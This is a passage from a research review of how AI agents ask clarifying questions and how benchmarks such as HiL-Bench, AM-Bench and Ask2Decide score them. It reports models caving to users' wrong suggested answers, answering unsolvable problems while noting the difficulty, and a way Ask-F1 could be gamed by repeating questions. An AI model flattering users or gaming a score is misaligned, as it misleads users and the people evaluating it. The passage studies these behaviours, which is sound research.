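All five models gave a number for most of the unsolvable problems instead of pointing out that no answer existed. Some mentioned the difficulty but answered anyway. Claude did so in about 70% of its wrong answers to these problems and Phi-4 in about 42%, according to a classifier that was right three quarters of the time.

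GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also gave up many correct answers. Out of 100 solvable problems, it would fix about three wrong answers and abandon 30 to 40 right ones. The form of the challenge mattered most for Mistral, which kept 92.2% of its correct answers when the user repeated the answer and asked if it was sure, but 63.1% when the user suggested 36 as the answer.

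Claude kept nearly all its correct answers to solvable problems, but readily accepted the user's suggested answer when a problem had no solution. It answered 36 to 1,127 of the unsolvable problems after the user suggested that number. The suggestion did not make GPT-4o answer 36 more often.

These models are far behind current ones, and the percentages for wrong answers to solvable problems rest on few cases, about 50 for Claude. The test also differs from most corrections agents receive. "Are you sure?" contains no new information, and a user's opinion can't change the solution to a maths problem. But if a user says "quarterly" means the fiscal quarter, the agent should accept it, because the user decides what the request means.

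An agent therefore has to separate what the user wants from what is true. The user can decide that the report should cover August to October, but not whether the October sales file exists or whether a website has dates in 2026. An agent like GPT-4o might keep using the calendar quarter after the user has corrected it, while one that accepted corrections as easily as Mistral might put a wrong total in the report because the user misremembered it.

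### Checking an answer before acting on it

None of these studies tested a procedure for handling answers, but the failures suggest one. The agent works out what the answer changes and tells the user, checks whether the change fits the files or website it is using, and asks again only if it finds a conflict.

If the user answers "fiscal", the agent might write, "The report will cover August to October." Naming the months could help a user who had confused the two calendars notice the mistake, while repeating "fiscal" wouldn't. Like a stated assumption, the message needs no reply. In the earlier example, a user who answered wrongly one time in ten caused an average of 4 minutes of rework. If naming the months let the user catch half of those mistakes immediately, it would save about 2 minutes on average and take perhaps half a minute to read.

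The agent then looks for anything that conflicts with the user's answer. If there is no October sales file, the agent can't follow the answer for now. If every report to Paris in the past two years covered a calendar quarter, the answer is only surprising, and the user may have a good reason for the change. On the website with data for 2024, the agent would have found the conflict by checking the available dates before entering 2025.

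If there is a conflict, the next question should be about it. Asking "Which quarter?" again would probably get the same answer, as "Sir?" did from the caller with no phone. Schegloff has a better example from a radio programme. The host asks a caller with a fear of bridges what they are afraid of, and the caller doesn't know. The host then asks whether the fear is of driving off the edge or of getting hit while on the bridge, and the caller says it is something like going off the edge.

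The agent could ask, "The October sales file isn't in the folder yet. Should I wait for it, or send August and September now?" The user might reply that they want to wait but don't know when the file is due. Asking them again won't help, so the agent should find out who prepares the file.

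## How benchmarks decide that a question was good

A user can usually tell from the finished report whether the agent's question was worth answering, but benchmark designers have to judge thousands of runs, so they need a scoring rule. Some rules give credit for any question, while others give credit only if the agent then completes the task.

### What different rules reward

The least demanding rule checks only whether the agent asked. When PersonaCUABench required GPT-6 Astra to ask, the model did much better by this rule but no better on the tasks. An agent preparing the quarterly report would satisfy the rule even if it asked only "Is there anything else I should know?" and guessed the quarter after the user said no.

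*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents agents from scoring well by always asking. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one task of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, for example because a parameter is missing or the evidence conflicts. It gets credit only for handling both correctly, so an agent that always asks scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. If the task involves changing something, a program also checks what the agent did, so an agent fails if it cancels a flight before asking about contradictory rebooking instructions. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. But nobody answers the agent's question, and a refusal scores as much as a question, so the score doesn't show whether an answer would have helped.

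Researchers studying web search used an older rule, which compares the agent's question with questions people have written. For two datasets, Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2020), people wrote clarifying questions about ambiguous search queries, and search systems earned credit for picking those questions out of a larger collection. When a system writes its own question, researchers can count the words it shares with a reference question. If the reference is "Which quarter should the report cover?", an agent that asks "Which customers should the report cover?" matches five of the six words but learns nothing about the quarter. Asking "Do the figures stop in September or October?" would settle the matter but shares only the word "the".

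A single reference question is also a doubtful standard because people often disagree about which question is best, as Rao and Daumé's experts did. Qulac and ClariQ also measure whether the user's answer improves the search results, a test that depends much less on how the question is worded.

QuestBench, which Li, Kim and Wang released in 2025, doesn't use reference wording. Each of its problems lacks one fact, and the model has to choose from a list the question that would supply it. The logic of the problem determines which choice is right, so nobody has to judge the question. But the list also hints at what is missing, so a model might pick "Which quarter?" from three options without having noticed on its own that the quarter was unclear. The model also can't ask a question that isn't listed, such as "Could you send me the last report Paris received?", which might settle the quarter,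 the currency and the format together.

A benchmark can also deliberately leave several details out of a task and count how many of them the agent asks about. An agent could then score well by asking about everything, so the designers need to penalise questions about other details. But the penalty also applies to good questions about details the designers didn't think of. If they deliberately left out only the quarter and the currency, an agent that asks whether customers' names may leave the country loses credit, even if a real user would be grateful for the question.

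The most demanding rule judges a question by whether the agent completes the task. LHAW, a 2026 benchmark, removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking the user. Success matters more to a user than any property of the question, but it also depends on luck and on the agent's other work. An agent that asks about paper size and then guesses the calendar quarter will be right seven times in ten, and its useless question will appear in those successful runs. Another agent might ask about the quarter, get the right answer and then fail the task by adding up a column incorrectly. CLEAT addresses much of this problem by comparing runs with and without a question, and Ask2Decide looks for questions that uncover facts that change the decision.

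### AM-Bench and the answers nobody gave

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the scoring rule. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting folder permissions, and made seven versions of each. One version has complete instructions, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models in four harnesses, which are the programs that manage a model's tools and the information it sees. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all.

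The agents could ask questions, but nobody replied. In one missing-goal version, the request names a file and lists things the agent must not open, but leaves out what to do with the file. Asking is about the only sensible response, but an agent that asks and waits will fail the task, so its question counts as a failure under observed success.

To get around this, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the user had answered. GPT-5.5 read the record of each run and labelled it as clarifying if the agent had explicitly asked at least once for information or permission needed for the task. The researchers audited these labels. They then calculated an estimated result for each run:

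estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If the agent didn't ask, its score is J. If it asked and failed, but succeeded in two of its three runs with complete instructions, its score is two thirds.

| What was wrong with the instructions | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success |
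|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

The formula does not depend on what the agent asked. If the instructions don't specify what a file should contain, an agent that asks where to save it gets the same credit as one that asks about the contents. An agent that wrote "Please confirm the output format" in every run would have an estimated success rate of 76.5% in every row of the table, including the last, where none of the 2,880 actual runs succeeded.

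Huang and colleagues chose this method so that their comparison would not depend on how a particular simulated user answers. The concern is reasonable, since some of PersonaCUABench's simulated users gave answers that contradicted the task. They state that they assume the user supplies everything that was missing and the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. The estimate also does not account for the time and effort of the exchange or any rule the agent broke before asking.

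Most of the paper doesn't depend on this estimate. Two of its three research questions, how gaps affect the agents' work and how models and harnesses compare, are answered with observed results. The third is about clarification. The researchers observed how often agents asked, but they used the formula for every result about how much asking could help.

One of those conclusions is that clarification could reverse the order of two conditions. Agents did 12.5 percentage points worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but the estimate puts them 5 points ahead with clarification. If real answers produced the same fraction of the estimated gain in both conditions, that fraction would have to exceed about 70% for the order to change. The reversal is far from certain, because on PersonaCUABench's information tasks, agents that asked about a missing requirement met it only about half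 as often as agents that knew it from the start.

The small gains for constraints are more informative, because they remain small even with such generous assumptions. Agents rarely asked about constraints, so even perfect answers would have helped little. But agents often had no reason to ask. In the meeting task, the complete instructions forbid opening certain confidential material. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that follows its instructions breaks a rule it had no way of knowing about.

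The estimate also changes the ranking of harnesses. NullClaw's observed success was 2.3 points below the Codex harness's, but its estimated success was 6.4 points above. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. They might be better at noticing gaps, or they might ask more readily. The formula can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody checked whether the questions were about the gaps.

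### Planted gaps in HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench checks what the agent asks about. The benchmark, introduced in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), uses 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 questions from BIRD, which agents answer by writing database queries. Human experts planted three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another asks for hydrocarbons that contain metals, although hydrocarbons consist only of carbon and hydrogen.

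Each blocker has to be realistic and prevent a correct result. It must have one exact answer, which the agent can't guess, find in the files or infer from the answer to another blocker. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if the models they used for checking almost always failed it without asking, and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers. An agent is therefore unlikely to succeed by luck, which removes a major weakness of judging by task success alone.

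The agent asks through a tool that either returns the answer to a blocker or replies "irrelevant question". The main score, Ask-F1, combines two proportions:

- Precision = relevant questions / all questions
- Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays low if either proportion is low. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8% because only four of its questions were relevant. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, while Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

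The next table gives the paper's main results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task type and model | Solved with all answers given | Solved when free to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
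| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Programming, GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

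All four models could complete most of the tasks when they had the answers, but few of their attempts succeeded when they had to ask. Some asked too few questions to have much chance. Database tasks have four blockers on average, and each question can resolve only one. GPT-5.3 Codex asked one question per task, so it could resolve at most about a quarter of the blockers.

Ask-F1 measures how efficiently an agent asks questions, and a higher score doesn't always mean that the agent solves more tasks. On programming tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but solved the most tasks. An agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task, but irrelevant questions lower its precision without making its solution wrong.

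The researchers also tested whether the agent needs to inspect its environment before it can ask good questions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the tool for asking, but no way to inspect the database or the company's definitions. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. This test covered one model and one type of task, but the large drop supports reading before asking.

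### Teaching and telling agents to ask

In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 32B, a small open model, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the proportion of blockers it had found. They trained the model on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 other tasks of each type. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and the model also solved more tasks of both types.

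Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill. That is plausible, but both types of task use the same tool, kinds of blockers and scoring, so the model may partly have learned to ask questions that score well with this tool. The rewards also favour asking. Even without the points at the end, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one in four chance of being about a blocker. A user who found three of every four questions irrelevant would probably turn the tool off.

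Instructions alone can also make a large difference. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses people use in practice. With its normal settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 asked an average of 0.5 questions and solved 7% of tasks. When they told it that it must ask or it would fail, and that answers implied by the existing code weren't good enough, it asked an average of 4.7 questions and solved 53%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15%, even with the best instructions they found.

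These instructions suit HiL-Bench better than ordinary work. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers whose answers are never in the files, so an agent loses little by assuming that something is missing and that it can't work out the answer. An agent given the same instructions for the quarterly report would ask about the page layout, even though it could find the answer in last quarter's report. Adding versions of the tasks with nothing missing, as in AgentAbstain's pairs, would reveal agents that ask whether or not they need to.

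Current models do much better than those in the original paper. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0, though their margins of error, about four points, overlap. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. The ranking's measure is unlabeled but appears to be the share of tasks solved, because several older models' scores nearly match that share in the paper and are far from their Ask-F1. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks in the paper but now scores 38.3, so the test conditions may have changed. Even allowing for that, the best models now solve nearly as many of these tasks as the strongest earlier models did when given all the missing information.

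This is progress, but the share of tasks solved doesn't show how many questions the newer models needed. Scale Labs has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so some models may have trained on them or on similar ones.

### What the answering tool ignores

The tool that answers the agent's questions has a much easier job than a real user. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with descriptions of the blockers and sample questions about them. If the question matches, the tool returns the exact answer. Suppose somebody planted two blockers in the report task, one about the quarter and one about the currency. Under the published rules, the tool would probably treat the following questions like this:

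| Agent's question | Reply from the tool | Possible reply from a real user |
|---|---|---|
| "quarter def??" | The exact months | "What are you asking?" |
| "You mean the calendar quarter, don't you?" | The exact months | "Yes", from someone who isn't sure |
| "Which quarter and which currency should I use?" | Only the months or only the currency | Both, or whichever the user remembers to answer |
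| "What else does Paris need in the report?" | "irrelevant question" | "Euros, please, and they want it in French" |

Phrasing therefore hardly matters, as long as the question identifies the missing information. An agent gains nothing from explaining why it is asking, offering clear options or writing for someone who hasn't read the files. A leading question does no harm either, because the tool never agrees out of politeness.

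Answerability matters even less in HiL-Bench, because the tool has the correct answer to every planted gap and returns it without consulting anyone. In the CLARITI experiments, by contrast, questions could fail because the user didn't have the information. HiL-Bench therefore can't show whether an agent would ask for an error message the user can copy or for an explanation only a specialist could give.

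HiL-Bench's tool also rejects broad questions, which address a general topic without identifying what information is missing. This is partly justified, because such questions leave the user to find the problem. But people sometimes answer a broad question with a detail the agent didn't know to ask for, and an agent that learns from HiL-Bench would stop asking broad questions.

Compound questions also get less credit than they deserve. The tool matches each one to at most one blocker, so that the agent has to find every gap separately. This simplifies scoring, but it gives the agent no advantage for asking two things at once, even though a real user might prefer one interruption to two. Ask-F1 counts questions rather than interruptions, so four questions in one message could get the same score as four spread over an afternoon.

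An agent can raise its Ask-F1 by repeating questions. The training reward penalises repeats, but Ask-F1 counts every question about a blocker as relevant, including one the agent has already asked. The agent that resolved four of five blockers with 50 questions scored 14.5%. If it asked one of its good questions another 50 times, 54 of its 100 questions would be relevant. Its precision would rise to 54% and its Ask-F1 to 64.5%, although it would have learned nothing new. No model is known to have done this. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the harmonic mean prevents question spam, but it doesn't prevent this kind. Counting only the first question about each blocker as relevant would.

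HiL-Bench handles relevance to the task much better. Each blocker prevents a correct result, so an agent can't earn credit by asking about the paper size or the day of the Paris meeting. But HiL-Bench gives all blockers equal weight, so a question that saves hours of work counts the same as one that saves a minute.

### Language models as judges

AgentAbstain, AM-Bench and HiL-Bench all use language models to judge what agents write, so their results depend on how accurate those judgements are. *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It compared language models' annotations of other-initiated repairs in two sets of recorded conversations with human annotations. Agreement was weak, especially on whether somebody was signalling trouble. The models relied on particular words instead of the context, and often gave reasonable-sounding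 but misleading explanations for their choices.

*Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) counts 47 repairs in seven hours of French video calls between an expert and a novice, and 378 in eight hours of Dutch conversations between people matching objects. A judge therefore has to find rare events, and some of the evidence isn't in the words. A program that also used the participants' gaze, faces and gestures detected repairs better than one that used only text and sound.

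An agent's typed question is easier to judge because it is usually explicit, and HiL-Bench's judge only has to compare it with a short list of blockers. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the judge accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. But if the judge's errors were independent, an agent that asked one relevant question about each of four blockers would have only about a 69% chance of getting all four answers on the first try. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but that would lower its precision.

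A judge that relies on a question's wording is more likely to be wrong when the question's value depends on the conversation. "Which quarter do you mean?" looks like a good clarifying question, but it is useless if the user wrote "July to September" two messages earlier. A judge looking for a question about quarters could also easily reject "Will Paris compare these figures with the annual accounts?", even though a "yes" would strongly suggest that the user means the fiscal quarter.

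Language models also help explain why agents fail, and those explanations need checking too. Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failures on HiL-Bench. When the model repeated the work, its agreement with its first classifications was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But it could have made the same mistakes both times, and they report only spot checks of its agreement with people.

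Elfeki and colleagues base a prominent finding on one of these classifications. They write that in 45% of its "alignment failures", Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, and they present this as evidence that Claude notices uncertainty but doesn't resolve it. The paper's appendix shows that the figure represents nine of 20 failures on database tasks, in runs where Claude had no tool for asking questions. When it had the tool, the figure was eight out of 20. Those eight are better evidence of a failure to ask, but they are very few, and somebody would still have to read the runs to find out whether Claude had already tried asking.

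## Whether questions uncover facts that change the decision

HiL-Bench can check whether a question matches a planted gap, but it can't measure how much the answer matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans, assigning aircraft to gates and drawing up nurses' rosters. For nearly all of them, a solver program can find the best plan both with and without a missing fact, so nobody has to judge how much the fact matters. OR-Clarify, a related benchmark from *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026), also hides requirements of planning problems, but it scores agents on how many they recover before modelling.

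### Hidden facts and their twins

In each Ask2Decide task, the agent gets a short request and a set of records, such as addresses, distances and vehicle capacities. A person or a language model plays the operator, who has some facts that aren't in the records. The agent can question the operator, use a solver and submit a plan. A separate program, the judge, has access to all the facts and scores the plan.

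The hidden facts are the kind that real records often miss. A road may be closed after an accident, a hotel chain may have placed a new order, or a carer's certificate may have lapsed while the records still list it. Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 change the best plan for an agent that knows all the others.

Another 95 are twins, each of which has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns a different object and leaves the best plan unchanged. In the quarterly report example, "The Paris team works in fiscal quarters" might have the twin "The Lyon team works in fiscal quarters", which sounds just as important but doesn't affect a report for Paris. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the relevant facts.

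### The regret of not knowing a fact

The judge gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1:

ℓ(x; S) = 1 if plan x breaks any condition, otherwise min{1, (f(x; S) − z(S)) / |z(S)|}

Here S is the set of hidden facts that apply, f(x; S) is the cost of plan x, and z(S) is the lowest possible cost. A workable plan that costs 20% more than the best one has a loss of 0.2, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1.

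The value of learning a fact h is its minimax regret, a measure that Tang and colleagues take from the statistician Leonard Savage:

Δ(h, S) = min over x of max{ℓ(x; S), ℓ(x; S + h)}

For each possible plan, the solver computes the loss if h is true and the loss if h is false, and keeps the larger. It then finds the plan whose larger loss is smallest. That loss is the regret, which even the most cautious agent risks by not asking. The regret is 0 if one plan is best in both cases.

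Suppose the agent can write only the calendar report or the fiscal report, and a wrong guess wastes 40 minutes. The regret is 40 minutes because either choice could be wrong. If the agent could also send both reports, which would take readers 10 extra minutes whichever one they wanted, the regret would fall to 10 minutes.

Unlike the expected value of information, minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. The regret of choosing a single report is 40 minutes whether the calendar quarter is 70% or 96% likely. *UCP-Networks* (2013) calls the rule reasonable when probabilities aren't available, as is often the case when an agent hasn't worked with this dispatcher before. But because the rule ignores probabilities, Ask2Decide gives a very unlikely road closure as much weight as a likely one with the same consequences.

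One of the benchmark's tasks is a dial-a-ride problem, in which the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. Three of the hidden facts show how the regret can change as the agent learns more:

| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows every other fact |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
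| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 (twin) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the shortest plan according to the records covers 100 kilometres, and a plan that brings vehicle 1 back by 10:00 covers 135.3 kilometres. If the 10:00 deadline applies, the 100-kilometre plan fails and has a loss of 1. If it doesn't, the longer plan is still usable but 35.3% longer than necessary. The longer plan is therefore safer, with a worst loss of 0.353. Once the agent knows the other facts, the best plan already comes close to meeting the deadline, so meeting it adds only 0.7% to the distance.

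The ride limit, by contrast, lengthens the best plan only when combined with the other facts. If the agent knows only the records, one of the shortest plans already keeps every ride under 25 minutes. The other facts rule that plan out, and the limit then makes the best remaining plan 14.1% longer.

An agent that judged each question separately, using only the records, would see no reason to ask about the ride limit. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a system that works roughly this way, asking whichever question could reduce regret most and stopping when regret is acceptably low. According to *UCP-Networks*, a method of this kind can miss a series of questions that would help only in combination. An agent can partly avoid this problem by recalculating after each answer, so that it asks about the ride limit after learning about vehicle 1.

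A fact can also reduce profit without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its old price, and $5,110 if maltose were. Asking about the glucose price would make the agent's profit forecast more accurate, but the best blend would stay the same, so not knowing the price has a regret of 0 once the agent knows the other facts. The new maltose price does change the best blend, and not knowing it has a regret of 0.093.

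### What four models found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. They also ran each model with all the hidden facts included in the request, to distinguish failures caused by poor questions from those caused by poor planning.

| Model | Questions per task | Initial plans that couldn't work | Average loss of the initial plan | Average loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
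| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. They could therefore solve most of these problems but didn't find out enough about them. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because its average loss on a group of 17 large tasks was 0.59 even when it had every fact.

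The next table shows how many of the relevant facts and twins each model had learned before submitting its initial plan.

| Model | Relevant facts, all tasks | Twins, all tasks | Relevant facts, 17 large tasks | Twins, 17 large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | – | – |

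The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins. Some of this gap may be luck, since the operator sometimes volunteered facts, but the gap is similar (5 to 12 points) when counting only facts the models had asked about. Learning half of the relevant facts is often not enough, because a task has about three on average and missing one can ruin the plan.

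On the large tasks, the models showed no clear preference for asking about relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on these tasks, compared with 3.3 on the easiest ones, but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Asking more questions evidently didn't make up for choosing them poorly.

These tasks are also hard to investigate by asking because any of the many flights, vessels or clients might have a new condition. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers questions about no more than three objects at a time, so an agent can cover at most 45 objects. It has to use its draft plan to choose which objects to ask about, such as the one vessel whose late arrival would delay all the others.

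Even a perfect agent would probably learn some twins. Suppose its best plan for the dial-a-ride task brings vehicle 2 back at 10:35. The actual deadline of 10:40 doesn't affect the plan, but the agent can't know that before asking, and a 10:30 deadline would have ruled the plan out, so the question is reasonable. Ask2Decide calculates regret from the actual fact, not from the other answers the operator might have given. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that chooses questions by their regret, but they haven't reported results for one, so it is unclear how large a gap between relevant facts and twins a good agent could achieve.

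The measured gaps are also uncertain. Tang and colleagues ran each model only once per task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals overlap considerably, at 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins. They describe the benchmark as ongoing work, and some details don't yet match, such as the number of hidden facts in the dial-a-ride task, which is five in the main text and six in the appendix. Three of the four models are "Flash" versions, which developers design for speed and low cost, so the strongest current models may ask better questions.

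### Why the initial plan counts

If the operator rejects a plan, the agent may revise it up to twice, but its benchmark score depends only on the initial plan. The agent has this information before it starts.

When a user rejects an agent's work, the agent gets information it never asked for. For example, if the agent has noticed only two possible meanings of "quarter" and the user rejects a report on the calendar quarter, it can switch to the fiscal one. The corrected report would not be evidence that the agent knew what to ask. An agent working without supervision might also have sent out the wrong figures before the user could reject them.

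Judging models only by their final plans can hide differences in how well they find out what they need. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. The other three models began with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. DeepSeek finished with optimal plans for 51% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol for 49%, although at the first attempt GPT-6.1 Sol had produced them for 28% of tasks and DeepSeek for only 16%.

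Revisions helped mostly on the smaller tasks. On the 17 large ones, every model's final average loss was still at least 0.77, perhaps because the plan could fail for several reasons and the agent had only two chances to find them all.

### Why "Any other constraints?" gets no answer

The operator answers only questions about specific objects. It gives the new deadline if the agent asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but reveals nothing if the agent asks "Any other constraints?" Without this rule, an agent could get every hidden fact with one question, and the benchmark couldn't be used to measure whether the agent had worked out what mattered.

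Other researchers have also had to limit how much one question can reveal. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), one player in a version of Battleship questions another about where the ships are. The researchers allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, because a player could otherwise ask for the coordinates of all the ships. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) never volunteers anything and reveals a hidden detail only if the agent's question matches it.

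Such rules are reasonable in a game, but a dispatcher can easily answer "Is anything different today?" They might say that vehicle 1 has to be back by ten and forget the ride limit, which has applied for years. The agent could then ask specific questions about whatever was still unclear. Like HiL-Bench, Ask2Decide gives no credit for opening with a broad question, although this worked for the American doctors who asked about "something else".

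Language models that simulate users also don't always follow rules about what to reveal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of a simulated user that was told to reveal one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. It revealed two or more hidden details in 20% of its answers to one assistant and 31% of its answers to another. The assistants had mostly asked about the right topic without naming the exact detail, so they learned more than the rules should have allowed.

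### How people answered the agent

Tang and colleagues studied how people respond to such questions by having 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent in every session. The participants answered the agent's questions in their own words and accepted or rejected its plans. They weren't experts in shipping or nursing, so they received written notes of the hidden facts. They could also see whether each plan would work and get a hint about which note a question concerned.

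The researchers compared the participants' 321 replies with those of a default simulated operator, a language model given the same notes and rules. They then used the recordings to build a second simulator, CalOp, which imitates how people reply.

| | People | Default simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply (characters) | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts revealed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
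| Replies to a wrong plan that withheld the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that were optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

People and the default simulator differed most in how they reacted to a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people said the plan was wrong or gave a hint, but didn't state the fact that would have corrected it. A user who writes only "No, that won't work" leaves the agent to find the problem, much as an agent's open request leaves the user to find it. The default simulator nearly always supplied the correction, so the agent could repair its plan without asking anything.

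The 43% figure may not apply outside the experiment. Participants were told to answer only questions about specific objects, and some may have thought that explaining a rejection would break this rule. The default simulator had the same rule and explained its rejections anyway, so the difference between the participants and the simulator is real in this setting. But a dispatcher who needed the vans to leave on time would have more reason to explain what was wrong. Participants could also answer every question from their notes, while a real dispatcher may never have heard about the carer's certificate, or may know about it but not connect it with the agent's question.

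CalOp produces each reply in three steps. First, a program uses rates measured among nine of the participants to decide how to respond, such as whether to explain a rejection and how long the reply should be. A language model then selects the facts the agent asked about. Finally, the model writes the reply in the style of real ones.

Averaged over 11 measures, CalOp's replies differed from people's by about 21%, compared with 40% for the default simulator. This comparison includes the nine participants whose behaviour CalOp copies, so it partly tests CalOp on its own source material. Only 1.1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented. A scripted agent that asked it about every hidden fact found the best plan in 21 of 22 tasks. In the other task, CalOp mentioned a football match but didn't say that the person couldn't attend.

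The evidence that agents reach the same results with CalOp as with people is weaker. The average loss of the final plans was closer to the human figure with CalOp, but the share of optimal plans was closer with the default simulator. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both measures.

In a separate test on 24 tasks, DeepSeek produced 20 optimal final plans with the CalOp simulator and 17 with the default one. But its average loss was higher with CalOp (0.167 compared with 0.136), because four final plans were unworkable instead of three, and each of those counts as a total loss. The choice of simulator mattered much less than whether the agent had to ask for facts. When it had to ask, 14 initial plans were unworkable with the default simulator and 16 with CalOp, compared with only one or two when it had all the facts.

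The published validation of CalOp also covers only final plans, although Ask2Decide scores the initial plan. With human operators, 32.9% of DeepSeek's initial plans were unworkable, compared with 66.7% (16 of 24) with CalOp. The two tests used different solvers and slightly different tasks, so CalOp may not be the main cause of the difference. But agents might learn more from real operators than the benchmark's main results suggest.

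### Simulated users in other studies

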